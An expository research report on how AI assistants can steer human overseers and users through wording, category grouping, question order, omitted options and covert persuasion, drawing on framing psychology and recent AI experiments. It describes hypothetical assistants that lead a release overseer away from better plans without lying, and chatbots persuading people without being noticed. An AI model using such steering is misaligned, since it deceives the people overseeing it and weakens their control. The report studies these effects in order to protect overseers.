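A match with the poll also doesn't show that the assistant framed the issue neutrally, because a poll has a frame too. Its organisers choose the experts and the briefing material, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can do this from a "view from nowhere". If a briefing on AI release described the downsides of delay at length and barely mentioned untested uses, an assistant with the same emphasis would pass the test. The poll participants and the AI users also rated the same proposals in the same words,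 so comparing their ratings would not reveal whether the organisers had left out a better proposal. The similarity between the six models doesn't show neutrality either, since they may share a slant.

The test also requires a poll on the question being asked. An overseer who had already organised a poll about her release would hardly need the assistant's guidance. She could instead test the assistant on questions that fair discussions have already covered, and decide whether its record justifies trusting it on hers. Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match the polls. A model could reach the same conclusions by a less respectable route, and sometimes it might inform people better than a poll does.

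### Small biases that build up

An assistant that shifts each opinion slightly can have a much larger effect when people keep influencing one another. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving the author's voice and meaning. The models still introduced consistent biases. For example, Google's Gemma 3 made the posts it improved more favourable to feminism and less favourable to atheism.

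To study the long-run effect, the researchers gave each person in a model network an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour). At each step, a person's new opinion is an average of her original opinion, with weight λ, and the opinions her contacts appear to hold, with weight 1 − λ. The AI system changes a contact's apparent opinion from *x* to *mx* + (1 − *m*)ν, which pulls it towards a fixed value ν. The system therefore acts like an extra contact, shared by everyone in the network, whose opinion is always ν.

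If people are equally stubborn and everyone exerts as much influence as she receives, the long-run change in average opinion equals the average one-off change multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)).

Suppose the average opinion is 0.5, an AI system edits posts to pull every opinion a tenth of the way towards 0.8, and people give their original opinions a weight of 0.2. Editing everyone's posts once moves the average expressed opinion by 0.03. After many exchanges, the average settles about 0.086 higher than without the system, almost three times the one-off change. With a weight of 0.5, the long-run change would be slightly smaller than the one-off change. In simulations on real social networks where only some users relied on AI, the long-run change was up to 8.9 times the one-off change. These results come from a model of how opinions spread, not from tracking real people. But a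 panel of overseers who read one another's assessments only in an assistant's words would form a small network of this kind, and each member might approve every edit.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also audited "Explain this post", a feature on the social network X that uses the AI model Grok to add context to posts. They took 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against, and ran X's published instructions five times on each. This produced 1,170 claims, which another AI model classified by the side they supported. For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post and 10% opposed it, while for pro-life posts, most supported it and 4% opposed it. After allowing for repeated measurements, they estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to echo a pro-life post than a pro-choice one.

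They then left out X's four guidelines for Grok one at a time. Without the guideline that asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives", the bias was no longer statistically significant. The audit classified claims by the side they supported, not by accuracy, so all of them could have been true. The audit also shows that an assistant's good record may not last, because a company can change where the assistant leads people by editing one line of its instructions. Tsirtsis and colleagues think current European Union law is unlikely to prevent this.

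### Safeguards for the people an assistant represents

In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) proposes letting participants trace and challenge what a system writes about them. For each clause in a summary, the system would find the most similar contributions, then rewrite the clause leaving out each contribution in turn to see whether the clause changed. A participant could ask what her contribution had influenced, or why a clause was there.

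Participants could also challenge clauses and ask for alternative wording. In Zaghouani's example, 200 people discuss urban transport, and 12 of them want better access for disabled people. The draft mentions only "inclusive design", so one of the 12 objects that it omits wheelchair-accessible vehicles, and the system offers three alternatives. If enough participants object to a statement, perhaps 20%, the group has to reconsider it. Randomly chosen participants review the final text before everyone votes on it. Participants' representatives help decide in advance how much weight the system gives to minority views and to broad approval.

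Zaghouani presents this as a design for others to test and reports no results, but researchers have tried things similar to some of its parts. The best-tested part is the chance to challenge a summary. In three sets of experiments with the Habermas Machine, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68% of the time. To check whether they preferred it simply because they had worked on it, Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which some revisions ignored the critiques. Participants ranked revisions that used the critiques above those that ignored them. This shows that challenges produce statements people like better, but not that they remove a slant nobody has noticed.

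The evidence on ratification is weaker. Lazar and Manuali discuss an experiment in which 84% of participants said that a generated statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". They count the other 16% as having seen a significant divergence, and point out that participants might have preferred statements they were never shown. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a user study of tracing in a different setting, in which 26 people in research-oriented roles used an interface that matched each claim in an AI answer to evidence in scholarly papers. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests letting participants see and correct the machine's predictions of their rankings, but reports no test of this.

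People can also set the remit, the question that the group has to answer. Lazar and Manuali describe Recursive Public, a project in which participants posted short statements about AI policy and voted on one another's. A language model then grouped and summarised the arguments, and the project produced a list of priorities for further discussion. Participants can therefore help set an agenda, although the model still did the grouping here. None of the experiments with AI mediators described in this report compared a remit set by participants with one set by organisers.

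All these safeguards take people's time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediation makes the mediator faster, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. An overseer who uses an assistant because she can't read everything may not have time to trace and challenge its summaries either.

Tracing also works only for views that someone has contributed. Zaghouani's system would flag a group of opinions that the summary barely reflects. But if every member of a release panel starts from the assistant's list of three kinds of test, perhaps nobody will mention long unsupervised tasks. The members could then all ratify a summary that represents them faithfully, even though none of them had considered the main risk.

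## Whether wording and grouping change judgments when the facts do not

An assistant's list of three kinds of test could steer a release panel even if everything on the list is accurate. Psychologists and survey researchers measure such effects by giving different groups of people the same facts in different words or categories and comparing their answers.

### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would kill 600 people. The students chose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble. One group read the options described in terms of lives saved, and the other in terms of lives lost.

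| Group | Certain option | Gamble | Chose the certain option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% |
| Lives lost (155 students) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% |

If 200 of the 600 people survive, 400 die, so the two certain options are the same. So are the two gambles.

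Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, in which people see outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each extra life matters a little less than the one before. A later version values a gain of *x* at about *x*^0.88. Leaving aside the theory's adjustments to probabilities, saving 200 people for certain is worth 106, while a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth only 93. Losses follow a similar curve, so 400 certain deaths count as 195 and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths as 186. The certain option therefore looks better when people think about lives saved, and the gamble when they think about lives lost.

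The effect has held up, but it is smaller than it first seemed. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the experiment as part of a project with 36 samples and 6,344 participants. The difference between the two groups (Cohen's *d*) was 0.60 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 in the original. *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports similar figures, including 0.52 from a meta-analysis that corrected for unpublished results and 0.61, on a comparable measure, from a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries. In an earlier meta-analysis of problems like this one, 63% of people chose the certain option when it was described as a gain and 41% when it was described as a loss. If wording pushes everyone in the same direction, it changes the choice of about 22 people in 100.

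McDonald et al. (2021) found a framing effect of 0.50 on moral judgments, using 146 experiments with 49,564 participants, although they found evidence of publication bias. Some other kinds of framing have much smaller effects. Kühberger found no consistent evidence that it matters whether a message stresses the benefits of doing something or the disadvantages of not doing it.

The disease problem doesn't always produce the effect either. In *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025), 1,000 Americans answered a version about COVID-19 policy during the pandemic. The share choosing the certain option differed by only about five percentage points between the two wordings, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most other replications from 2020 found effects at least as large as the one in the 36 samples. Gaines described the first option as saving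 "200 of those 600 people", which makes it easier to see that 400 would die. He doubts this was the main reason for his result, because the answers that differed most from the original came from people who read about deaths.

Other experiments suggest that stating both numbers helps. Kühberger reports that the effect disappears when the description of the certain option includes both the people who are saved and the people who are not. An overseer could therefore ask an assistant to report both how many safety tests the system passed and how many it failed.

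### "Forbid" and "not allow"

Survey researchers noticed much earlier that opposite questions don't always get opposite answers. In a 1941 experiment by Donald Rugg, which Klein and colleagues describe, 62% of Americans said no when asked whether the United States should allow speeches against democracy. Only 46% said yes when asked whether it should forbid them.

One explanation is that the wording changes people's answers without changing their opinions, because people without a firm opinion say no to both questions. *Not forbidding isn't allowing* supports this with four experiments on 1,008 German adults. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* also concludes that the two questions measure similar attitudes, but that people translate those attitudes into a yes or a no differently for each.

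Even so, the wording matters if someone acts on the answers. Suppose most members of a release panel are undecided. They say no when asked "Should we allow the release?", so the system stays in the laboratory. They also say no when asked "Should we forbid the release?", so the company releases it. The wording moved the burden of proof without persuading anyone, as it did when the assistant asked for evidence of danger.

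### Two decisions that make sense only separately

Dividing a decision can lead people to a result they would reject if they saw it whole. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices at the same time:

- a certain gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a certain loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

The certain gain and the risky loss were chosen together by 73% of people, while only 3% took the risky gain and the certain loss. The popular combination gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The unpopular one gives the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, so it is $10 better in either case. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 people the two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one.

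The people in the first group saw both decisions and were told to look at both before choosing, but they still treated each one separately. An overseer who approves an assistant's proposals one by one has even less reason to consider their combined effect.

Dividing a risk into parts can also make a safeguard look better. Tversky and Kahneman mention an unpublished study of a hypothetical vaccine that cuts the risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked the vaccine less when told it worked in half of all cases than when told it gave full protection against one of two equally common virus strains. Similarly, a filter that stops half of all misuse may sound less impressive than one that completely stops one of two equally common kinds of misuse.

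### Support theory and unpacking

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of such effects on probability judgments in 1994. In their support theory, people judge descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can seem unequally likely. If exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A is

*P*(A, B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)),

where *s* is the support for a description, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to a person's mind. Unpacking a description into parts tends to increase its support. In a later version of the theory,

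*s*(A) ≤ *s*(A₁ or A₂) ≤ *s*(A₁) + *s*(A₂).

The first inequality holds because naming the parts reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked. The second holds because people tend to give the parts more support when they judge each one separately.

Tversky and Koehler asked students to estimate the chance that a death in the United States was from a given cause. Students who judged "natural causes" gave an average of 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages of 22%, 18% and 33% add up to 73%.

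*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) attributes the same pattern to random errors in memory. Suppose a person estimates how common an event is by recalling past cases and misreads each case with probability *d*. If the event's true probability is *p*, the average estimate is (1 − 2*d*)*p* + *d*. Dividing the event into *n* parts and adding up the estimates gives (1 − 2*d*)*p* + *nd*, which is (*n* − 1)*d* more than the estimate for the whole. With an error rate of 5%, dividing an event into three parts adds ten percentage points. The formula also predicts that estimates for an event and its opposite will add up to 100% on average, as experiments find.

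Both explanations imply that an overseer will probably judge a release more dangerous if the assistant asks about five possible kinds of accident than if it asks about accidents in general. Listing the kinds of accident may improve her estimate if she had forgotten a real danger.

### Missing branches

Leaving out a part can have a much larger effect. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied fault trees, diagrams that divide the possible causes of a failure into branches. They showed people a tree of reasons a car might not start and asked how many out of 100 failures each branch would account for. The tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems.

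People who saw the whole tree assigned 7.8% of failures to "all other problems" and another 39% to the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. A second group, who saw a tree without those three branches, should have assigned about 46.8% to "all other problems" if they had noticed what was missing, but they assigned only 14%. They gave most of the missing branches' share to the branches that remained. Experienced mechanics also gave too little weight to the missing branches.

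Of these experiments, the fault-tree study is the closest to the case of the assistant whose three kinds of test leave out long unsupervised tasks. It suggests that an overseer might not notice the gap, even if she expects to, and that adding a line for "other risks" would only partly solve the problem. The study also found that people gave a branch more weight when it was presented as two branches.

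### The pull towards equal shares

Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich offered an explanation in 2003 for why the number of categories matters. When people don't know how likely several possibilities are, they start by giving each an equal share and then adjust too little. For example, when people are asked how likely it is that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, they tend to think of two possibilities and start near one half. When they are asked how likely it is that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday, they tend to think of seven days and start near one seventh. They therefore tend to give a higher answer to the first question, although both questions are about the same event.

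A simple formula captures the idea. If a person's own evidence suggests a probability *p*, and she gives weight *w* to the equal share among *n* categories, her estimate is

*w*/*n* + (1 − *w*)*p*.

Suppose an overseer is estimating which kind of problem will cause the first serious incident after a release. Her evidence suggests a 70% chance that it will be a long unsupervised task and a 30% chance that it will be cybersecurity or biology. Her estimate gives half of the weight to this evidence and half to an equal split among the categories.

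| Categories the assistant offers | Equal share | Her estimate for long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Long tasks, everything else | 50% | 60% |
| Long tasks, cybersecurity, biology | 33% | 52% |
| Long tasks, biology, and four kinds of cyberattack | 17% | 43% |

Suppose she has decided to delay the release if she thinks one untested use is more likely than not to cause the first incident. The first two lists would then lead her to delay and the third to release, even though her evidence is the same in each case.

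The overseer can reduce the effect by learning more about the subject. If she gave the equal share a weight of only 0.1, her estimates would range from 65% to 68%. Fox and Robert Clemen confirmed in 2005 that the effect shrinks as people learn more, though they also found it among leading experts in decision analysis. But the effect is strongest on subjects an overseer knows little about, and those are the subjects on which she is most likely to need an assistant.

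She can also answer the question with two different groupings. In the example, her answers to the first and third lists are about 17 points apart, half the distance between the two equal shares. The weight is therefore one half, and anyone can then work backwards to the 70%. Real people won't follow the formula exactly, but a large gap between the two answers would still be a warning that the categories are largely shaping them.

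### Attention and the standard of judgment

An assistant can also affect which considerations an overseer uses to judge a decision. The evidence comes mostly from research on news. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. In 1972, they reported a correlation of about 0.97 between the issues voters considered important and the issues the news media emphasised. But a correlation can't show whether the news shaped voters' priorities or editors covered what voters already cared about.

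In experiments in the 1980s, Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder edited television news and showed it to people. Viewers who saw extra stories about a problem, such as the country's defences, came to consider it more important. They also gave the president's handling of that problem more weight when judging his overall performance. Daily briefings about a competitor's launch could affect an overseer in the same way.

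These experiments isolate the effect of attention less well than the disease problem isolates the effect of wording. Viewers who watched more stories about defence also learned more about it, and some may have had good reason to change their priorities.

### Whether equivalent wordings are really equivalent

A similar doubt applies to wordings that seem to state the same facts. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that a speaker's choice of words can be evidence. People are more likely to describe a glass as half full if it was empty before, so a listener who hears "half full" can reasonably infer that someone has been filling it. Two wordings are "information equivalent" only if the listener can learn nothing relevant to her decision from the choice between them. Otherwise, responding differently to them is not necessarily a mistake.

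Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply this to the finding that people prefer ground beef that is "75% lean" to beef that is "25% fat". The traditional explanation is that "lean" has pleasant associations. But shoppers may also learn from the label how the beef compares with other beef. "75% lean" may suggest that beef is usually less lean, and "25% fat" that it is usually less fatty.

The argument also works well for a question about television that Klein and colleagues repeated. People are less likely to say they watch more than two and a half hours a day if that is the highest answer on the list than if the list goes up to more than four and a half hours. The effect size was 0.49, almost the same as in the original experiment. People seem to treat the list as evidence of what is normal, which is sensible if its author knows what is normal. The same may be true of some people who ignored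 the missing branches of the fault tree, since they could assume an expert had drawn it.

The disease problem is harder to explain in this way. "200 people will be saved" might suggest that 200 is more than expected, or it might mean "at least 200". The psychologist David Mandel proposed the second possibility, and Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson tested it in *Exactly* (2013). They found that the effect persisted with more precise wording. Gaines recalls Kahneman's account of Tversky giving the problem to public-health officials, who responded with "embarrassed silence" when he pointed out their inconsistency. If they had inferred different facts from the two wordings, they could have defended their answers.

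Information leakage explains the two monetary decisions least well. Nothing implied by the question's wording could make it reasonable to prefer a combination that is $10 worse in every case, and everyone rejected that combination once they saw it. Fox and Clemen also found that people's guesses about what the questioner wanted did not fully explain their tendency towards equal shares.

Even where the objection succeeds, it offers an overseer limited protection. If an assistant says that a system "passed 97 of 100 tests", she may infer that 97 is a good score for such a system. That would be reasonable if an engineer who had seen many test results said it, but not if the assistant uses the positive wording whatever the score. She can ask how other systems did instead of relying on the inference.

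### Language models as judges

Developers often use language models to judge other models' answers, so the wording of a question may matter even when no human reads it. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether a text was toxic and whether it was non-toxic. A consistent judge says yes to one and no to the other. The tests covered truthfulness, toxicity, grammar, and whether a response gave practical help towards a prohibited goal.

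Every model sometimes gave contradictory answers. The smallest Llama model did so in 66% of cases, worse than guessing, while GPT-5 did so in about 6%. GPT-5's rate rose to almost 11% when it judged whether a response gave prohibited help, the task most like an overseer's work. The Llama models leaned slightly towards yes and OpenAI's models slightly towards no. A judge that leans towards no will let a few more responses through if asked "Is this harmful?" and block a few more if asked "Is this safe?"

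Hwang and colleagues note that they tested negation, not the contrast between gains and losses in the disease problem. Language models also do not always respond to wording as people do. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes earlier research in which nine models generally did not share people's biases on survey questions. It also describes a study in which models tended to answer no in English, whereas people tend to agree. *DeFrame* (2026) found that larger models were usually less sensitive to positive and negative wording.

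Some apparent effects of wording are only noise, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. To separate the two, *BiAxisBias* (2026) asked eight models whether they agreed with 40 statements. The models changed their answer at least once in 10.5% of cases across three equivalent wordings, and in 6.25% of cases when given an identical prompt three times. Wording therefore added about four percentage points, though with only eight models, that difference might not hold for models in general. In a smaller test, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent instructions to a judge on ten questions, with 20 trials each, and the majority verdict changed for several questions.

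Wording matters most when a judge has no clear preference. *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026) models this with the formula

*P* = σ((θ ± *m*)/*s*),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Here θ can stand for how strongly the model favours an action, *m* for how far the framing pushes it, and *s* for how gradually its preference turns into a definite answer. Suppose *m* and *s* are both 1. If θ is 0.5, the probability of approval is 82% with one framing and 38% with the other. If θ is 3, it is 98% or 88%, so the framing hardly matters. A developer could find the close cases by putting each question to the judge both ways and sending the contradictions to a person.

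That check won't help if both versions share a false assumption. *FramingQA* (2026) tests models on questions that assume either the right answer or a wrong one. Models gave inconsistent answers about the same facts because they reasoned from whatever the question assumed.

Grouping affects models too, though not always in the way it affects people. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) describes a test in which two models, Jev and Qwen3.8-27B, judged three labels separately when exactly one was correct. Jev's probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of 160 items, which is the pattern support theory describes in people. Qwen3.8-27B's added up to only 0.71. Lowering both models' probabilities to correct for the human bias would therefore make Qwen3.8-27B's worse.

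Training may reduce such errors. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) examines models that make decisions from images and measures how much their probabilities change when the answer options are regrouped. On questions the smallest model answered with at least 90% confidence, it scored 13.4 after ordinary training and 3.4 after training on regrouped questions (lower is better). On questions where its confidence was below 50%, the score fell only from 28.9 to 21.3.

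## How far an assistant can steer by choosing questions and options

In most experiments on wording and grouping, each person answers a single question. An assistant can ask several in a row and choose each one after hearing the last answer, so small effects might add up to a large one. Banchio and colleagues model an assistant that helps someone choose from a list, and study how far it could steer the choice.

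Each of the *n* options has a nonnegative value to the user and a payoff to the assistant, such as a commission. As in the restaurant example, each question divides the options into groups, and the user picks the group with the highest average value to her. She learns only these averages, not the values of individual options, and if two groups tie, she picks the one that suits the assistant. The assistant keeps dividing the group she picked until she picks a group with only one option.

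Suppose an overseer is considering four plans for a new AI system. She values releasing it now at 2, cancelling the project or delaying it for a year at 0, and running a trial with vetted users at 5. The assistant could begin in either of these ways.

| First question | Average values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Release now, or something else? | 2 against 1.67 | She releases the system, which is worth 2 |
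| Decide now (release or cancel), or keep testing (delay or trial)? | 1 against 2.5 | She keeps testing, then picks the trial, which is worth 5 |

In the first conversation, she missed the trial because the assistant had grouped it with two worthless plans, even though nobody hid it from her and every average she heard was correct. A chair who decides only the order of pairwise choices can't mislead an overseer who ranks the options consistently, but a chair who asks about groups of options can.

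### The floor under the user

No series of questions could lead this overseer to cancel the project or delay it for a year. The four plans are worth 1.75 on average, and in this model she can never end with an option worth less than the average of the whole list.

When the assistant divides a set of options into groups, the average of the whole set lies between the averages of the groups. The best group's average is therefore at least as high as the whole set's. She always picks the best group, so the average of the remaining options never falls. The last group contains one option, whose value must be at least the average she started with.

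An assistant that knows a user's values can get her to choose any option worth at least the average with one question: "Do you want this option, or something else?" An option worth at least the average of the whole list is also worth at least the average of the other options, so she takes it.

Even a hostile assistant that knows everything about her therefore can't make her do worse than she would on average by picking at random. If the four plans were worth 4, 5, 5 and 6, the worst she could get would be 5. This guarantee is much weaker when one option is far better than the rest. The option she takes must be worth at least the average of the others, but all of those except the best one might be worthless. With *n* options, she can then be sure of only 1/(*n* − 1) of the best one's value, which is a ninth if there are ten.

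She also never regrets an earlier answer, in Banchio and colleagues' sense. She would regret turning down a group if its average was at least as high as that of every group now on offer, and higher than at least one. This can't happen, because she chose the group with the highest average, and dividing it always produces a group with at least as high an average.

But this compares what she has now with the average of the options she gave up, not with the best of them. The overseer who chose to release the system is content because she got 2 instead of an average of 1.67, and she never learns that she passed up a plan worth 5. So users' satisfaction is poor evidence that an assistant hasn't steered them, as the experiment with charitable donations also suggested.

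### When the assistant has to guess

An assistant usually doesn't know the user's values. Banchio and colleagues ask what share of the best possible payoff the assistant can guarantee itself, whatever those values are.

Suppose the assistant earns $10 if the user takes option A, B or C, and $1 if she takes D. The hardest case for the assistant is when D is worth 3 to her, one other option is worth 1, and the other two are worth nothing. Say B is the option worth 1. The four options are worth 1 on average, so the assistant can get her to take B, but only if it asks about B first. If it asks about A first, she turns A down, which raises the average of the remaining options to 1.33. B is now below the average, and she will end up with D.

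An assistant that always opens with the same question will sometimes meet a user for whom it is the wrong one, and will then earn $1 when it could have earned $10. If it instead picks A, B or C at random to ask about first, it earns $10 a third of the time in these cases and $1 otherwise, which averages $4, or 40% of the maximum. Whatever the payoffs, with *n* options the best random plan guarantees more than 1/(*n* − 1) of the maximum. For four options that bound is a third, and the guarantee falls close to it if D earns the assistant almost nothing. To get the best guarantee, the assistant must open by setting one option against all the others.

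This guarantee is for the worst case and doesn't estimate how well an assistant would do with ordinary users, whose tastes it could often guess. In his Bocconi University article, Banchio applies it to the debate about algorithmic transparency, arguing that an assistant that always follows the same logic is fragile, like a waiter who always begins by recommending the most expensive dish. But the model measures success by the assistant's payoff. If the assistant's interests conflict with the user's, the fragility of a fixed plan protects her, because she gets the option she likes best when the plan fails. An overseer therefore has some reason to prefer an assistant that works through a known list of questions.

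The assistant gains far more power if it can leave options out. If the user assumes the list is complete and can't look elsewhere, the assistant can show her only its own favourite, and she is no longer guaranteed a minimum outcome. Hiding options stops helping the assistant if she knows the average value of the hidden options and will leave whenever it exceeds the value of the best option shown. In the release example, the overseer's best protection may be her freedom to reject every plan the assistant offers and look for others.

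### How much depends on a short-sighted user

The user in the model judges each group by its average and doesn't consider what the assistant will ask next. If the overseer instead judged each group by its best member, she would end with the trial whatever the assistant asked. People may often judge groups this way. A diner choosing between meat and fish might think of the best fish restaurant she knows rather than an average one.

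A cautious overseer might instead judge each group by its worst member, which would remove the floor. Suppose a year's delay is worth 1 to her and the other plans keep their earlier values. If the assistant asks "Delay for a year, or something else?", she will choose the delay because "something else" includes cancelling the project, even though the delay is worth only half the average of the four plans.

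The overseer also does better if she thinks one step ahead. When the assistant asks "Release now, or something else?", she learns that release is worth 2 and that the other three plans are worth 1.67 on average. If she says "something else" and then keeps picking the group with the highest average, she is sure to get at least 1.67. She risks losing at most 0.33, and one of the three plans could be worth as much as 5. In the model, she can't return to an option she has turned down. In a real conversation she usually can, so she would lose only time by asking what "something else" contains.

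Real users may also be easier to steer than the user in the model, who gets every average right, because people's estimates depend partly on how many categories they see.

### The price of a question

The company that runs an assistant may have a commercial reason to prefer one question to another. *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them* (Bhawalkar, Psomas and Wang, 2025) models a platform that sells an advertisement and chooses the question before it based partly on advertisers' interests. In the paper's example, a user asks about running shoes. She is equally likely to run on roads or trails, and to be a beginner or experienced. One advertiser sells professional trail shoes and the other sells road shoes for beginners.

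If the platform asks nothing, the advertisement is worth $15 to the advertiser who values it more. Asking the user whether she is an experienced trail runner raises its expected value to $20.25, and asking whether she wants trail shoes raises it to $24, so the platform asks about trail shoes. The question may suit her too, since an advertisement is worth more if she is likely to want the product, but the calculation doesn't otherwise include her interests. Bhawalkar and colleagues note that Perplexity, an AI search company, has already experimented with sponsored follow-up questions.

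### Experiments with persuasive assistants

Several experiments have found that chatbots can steer people's choices, but the chatbots did much more than choose questions and options. In an early experiment in January 2024, 528 people in the United Kingdom talked to a GPT-4 shopping assistant about two novels by Haruki Murakami and then said which they would buy (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*). The researchers instructed the assistant to favour one novel without lying. They estimate that 36% of participants would have switched if it had favoured the other. About 39% didn't notice the steering, but it also worked on those who did.

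Everyone in this experiment had the same two options. The assistant played up one book's strengths, played down its weaknesses, and mentioned it far more often than the other. It asked people about their tastes, but their answers didn't decide what it recommended. One participant liked fantasy and crime novels. The assistant admitted that the more fantastical book was closer to those tastes, but recommended the realistic one as a change.

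A larger experiment shows how much of the effect comes from order and how much from persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 Americans who read ebooks each chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500 titles. A random fifth of the books they saw were sponsored, so about 20% of people would have picked a sponsored book by chance. The last column of the table shows how accurately people identified the sponsored books afterwards. Anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero.

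| How people searched | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

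The rate rose from 22.4% with the search page to 61.2% with the persuasive chatbot, but little of that increase came from the agenda. Replacing the search page with a chatbot that also put sponsored books first added 4.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Instructing the chatbot to persuade added another 34.4 points. Chatbots with that instruction praised sponsored books effusively, tailored the pitch to the reader, and occasionally made false claims.

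Some of the chatbots' techniques come close to agenda control. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly. These are only associations, because the chatbots chose their own techniques in each conversation. But an assistant could treat a release plan the same way, describing it in one dull sentence and listing its drawbacks, without saying anything false.

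The experiment provides little evidence about steering through questions. The system picked the sponsored book at random from each set of five search results, so a chatbot had little to gain from narrowing the search one way rather than another. The experiment does support the point about satisfied users. When Salvi and colleagues offered people a dollar in place of their book, those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as likely to keep the book as everyone else. After they learned about the steering, the share who kept it fell by only about 5 percentage points.

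In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether framing alone can change people's views. They asked 336 Americans to rate their support for defence spending from 1 (a large decrease) to 8 (a large increase), before and after a conversation with one of three chatbots. Average support fell by 0.44 points among people who talked to a chatbot that favoured a decrease, fell by 0.25 among those who talked to a neutral one, and rose by 0.18 among those who talked to one that favoured an increase. Only the chatbot that favoured an increase had a significantly different effect from the neutral one.

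The instructions Wise and colleagues gave their chatbots don't support their conclusion that framing alone can shift people's choices. The researchers told both slanted chatbots to "persuasively convince the user" and the neutral one to avoid persuasion. Both slanted chatbots were also supposed to appeal to fiscal conservatism, so they differed mainly in the conclusion they argued for.

They also report a backfire effect, in which people moved away from a chatbot that clashed with their values, but the evidence for it is thin. Of the 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot that favoured a decrease, 12 moved towards higher spending, compared with 9 of the 35 who talked to the neutral one.

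Open questions may be a fairly weak way to change someone's mind. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compares several ways an AI system can help people evaluate information. Participants changed their initial answers 79.8% of the time when the system simply gave them an answer, and 62.8% of the time when it asked Socratic questions, the lowest rate of any method. People who couldn't answer the questions kept their original opinion. But "Release now, or something else?" works by limiting what the overseer can compare, so it doesn't need to change her mind about anything.

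Content also seems to matter more than delivery when people already hold a belief. *Just the Facts* (2026) examines conversations in which an AI system tries to talk people out of conspiracy theories. The system had much less effect when it had to persuade them without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. When it was not told to persuade and only supplied facts and counterarguments, belief still fell by 11.6 points on average, about as much as with the standard version. An assistant that could use only tone might therefore have little power over a well-informed overseer, but one that controls the agenda also decides which facts come up.

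### Rewrites that fit the context but change the goal

An assistant can steer people without trying to. Search engines often rewrite short or ambiguous queries, using what the user has recently searched for or watched. *WeFair* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies such a system for short videos on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, and distinguishes two kinds of error. In a hallucination, the rewritten query contains something that neither the query nor the context supports. In intent drift, the addition fits the context but isn't what the user wants now. For example, someone who searches for "crepe cake" might want to watch people eating it, but a system that knows her interests could turn the query into a search for recipes.

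An overseer could face the same problem. Suppose she has spent a week discussing cybersecurity with her assistant and then asks, "Should we release this system?" The assistant might take this to mean "Has the system passed its cybersecurity tests?" The new question comes entirely from their conversations, but it leaves out every other risk.

Ren and colleagues tested 14 combinations of models and settings on queries that needed rewriting. Intent drift was more common than hallucination in all of them, usually two to five times as common. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro drifted on 4.2% of these queries and hallucinated on 0.8%. One small model built for the task drifted on 16.5%. An overseer who checks a restatement only for invented details will therefore miss the more common error.

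Training can make drift worse. If a company rewards its system for rewrites that lead people to watch more videos, the system may learn to favour engaging topics over what the user asked for. Ren and colleagues got better results when they rewarded their system only for matching what users typed next, or for leaving a query alone when it was already clear. A system trained this way left 55% of the clear queries alone. When they added a reward based on what people went on to watch, that share fell to 16%. Adding other looser rewards, such as one for similarity in meaning, was about as harmful, so engagement wasn't the only problem.

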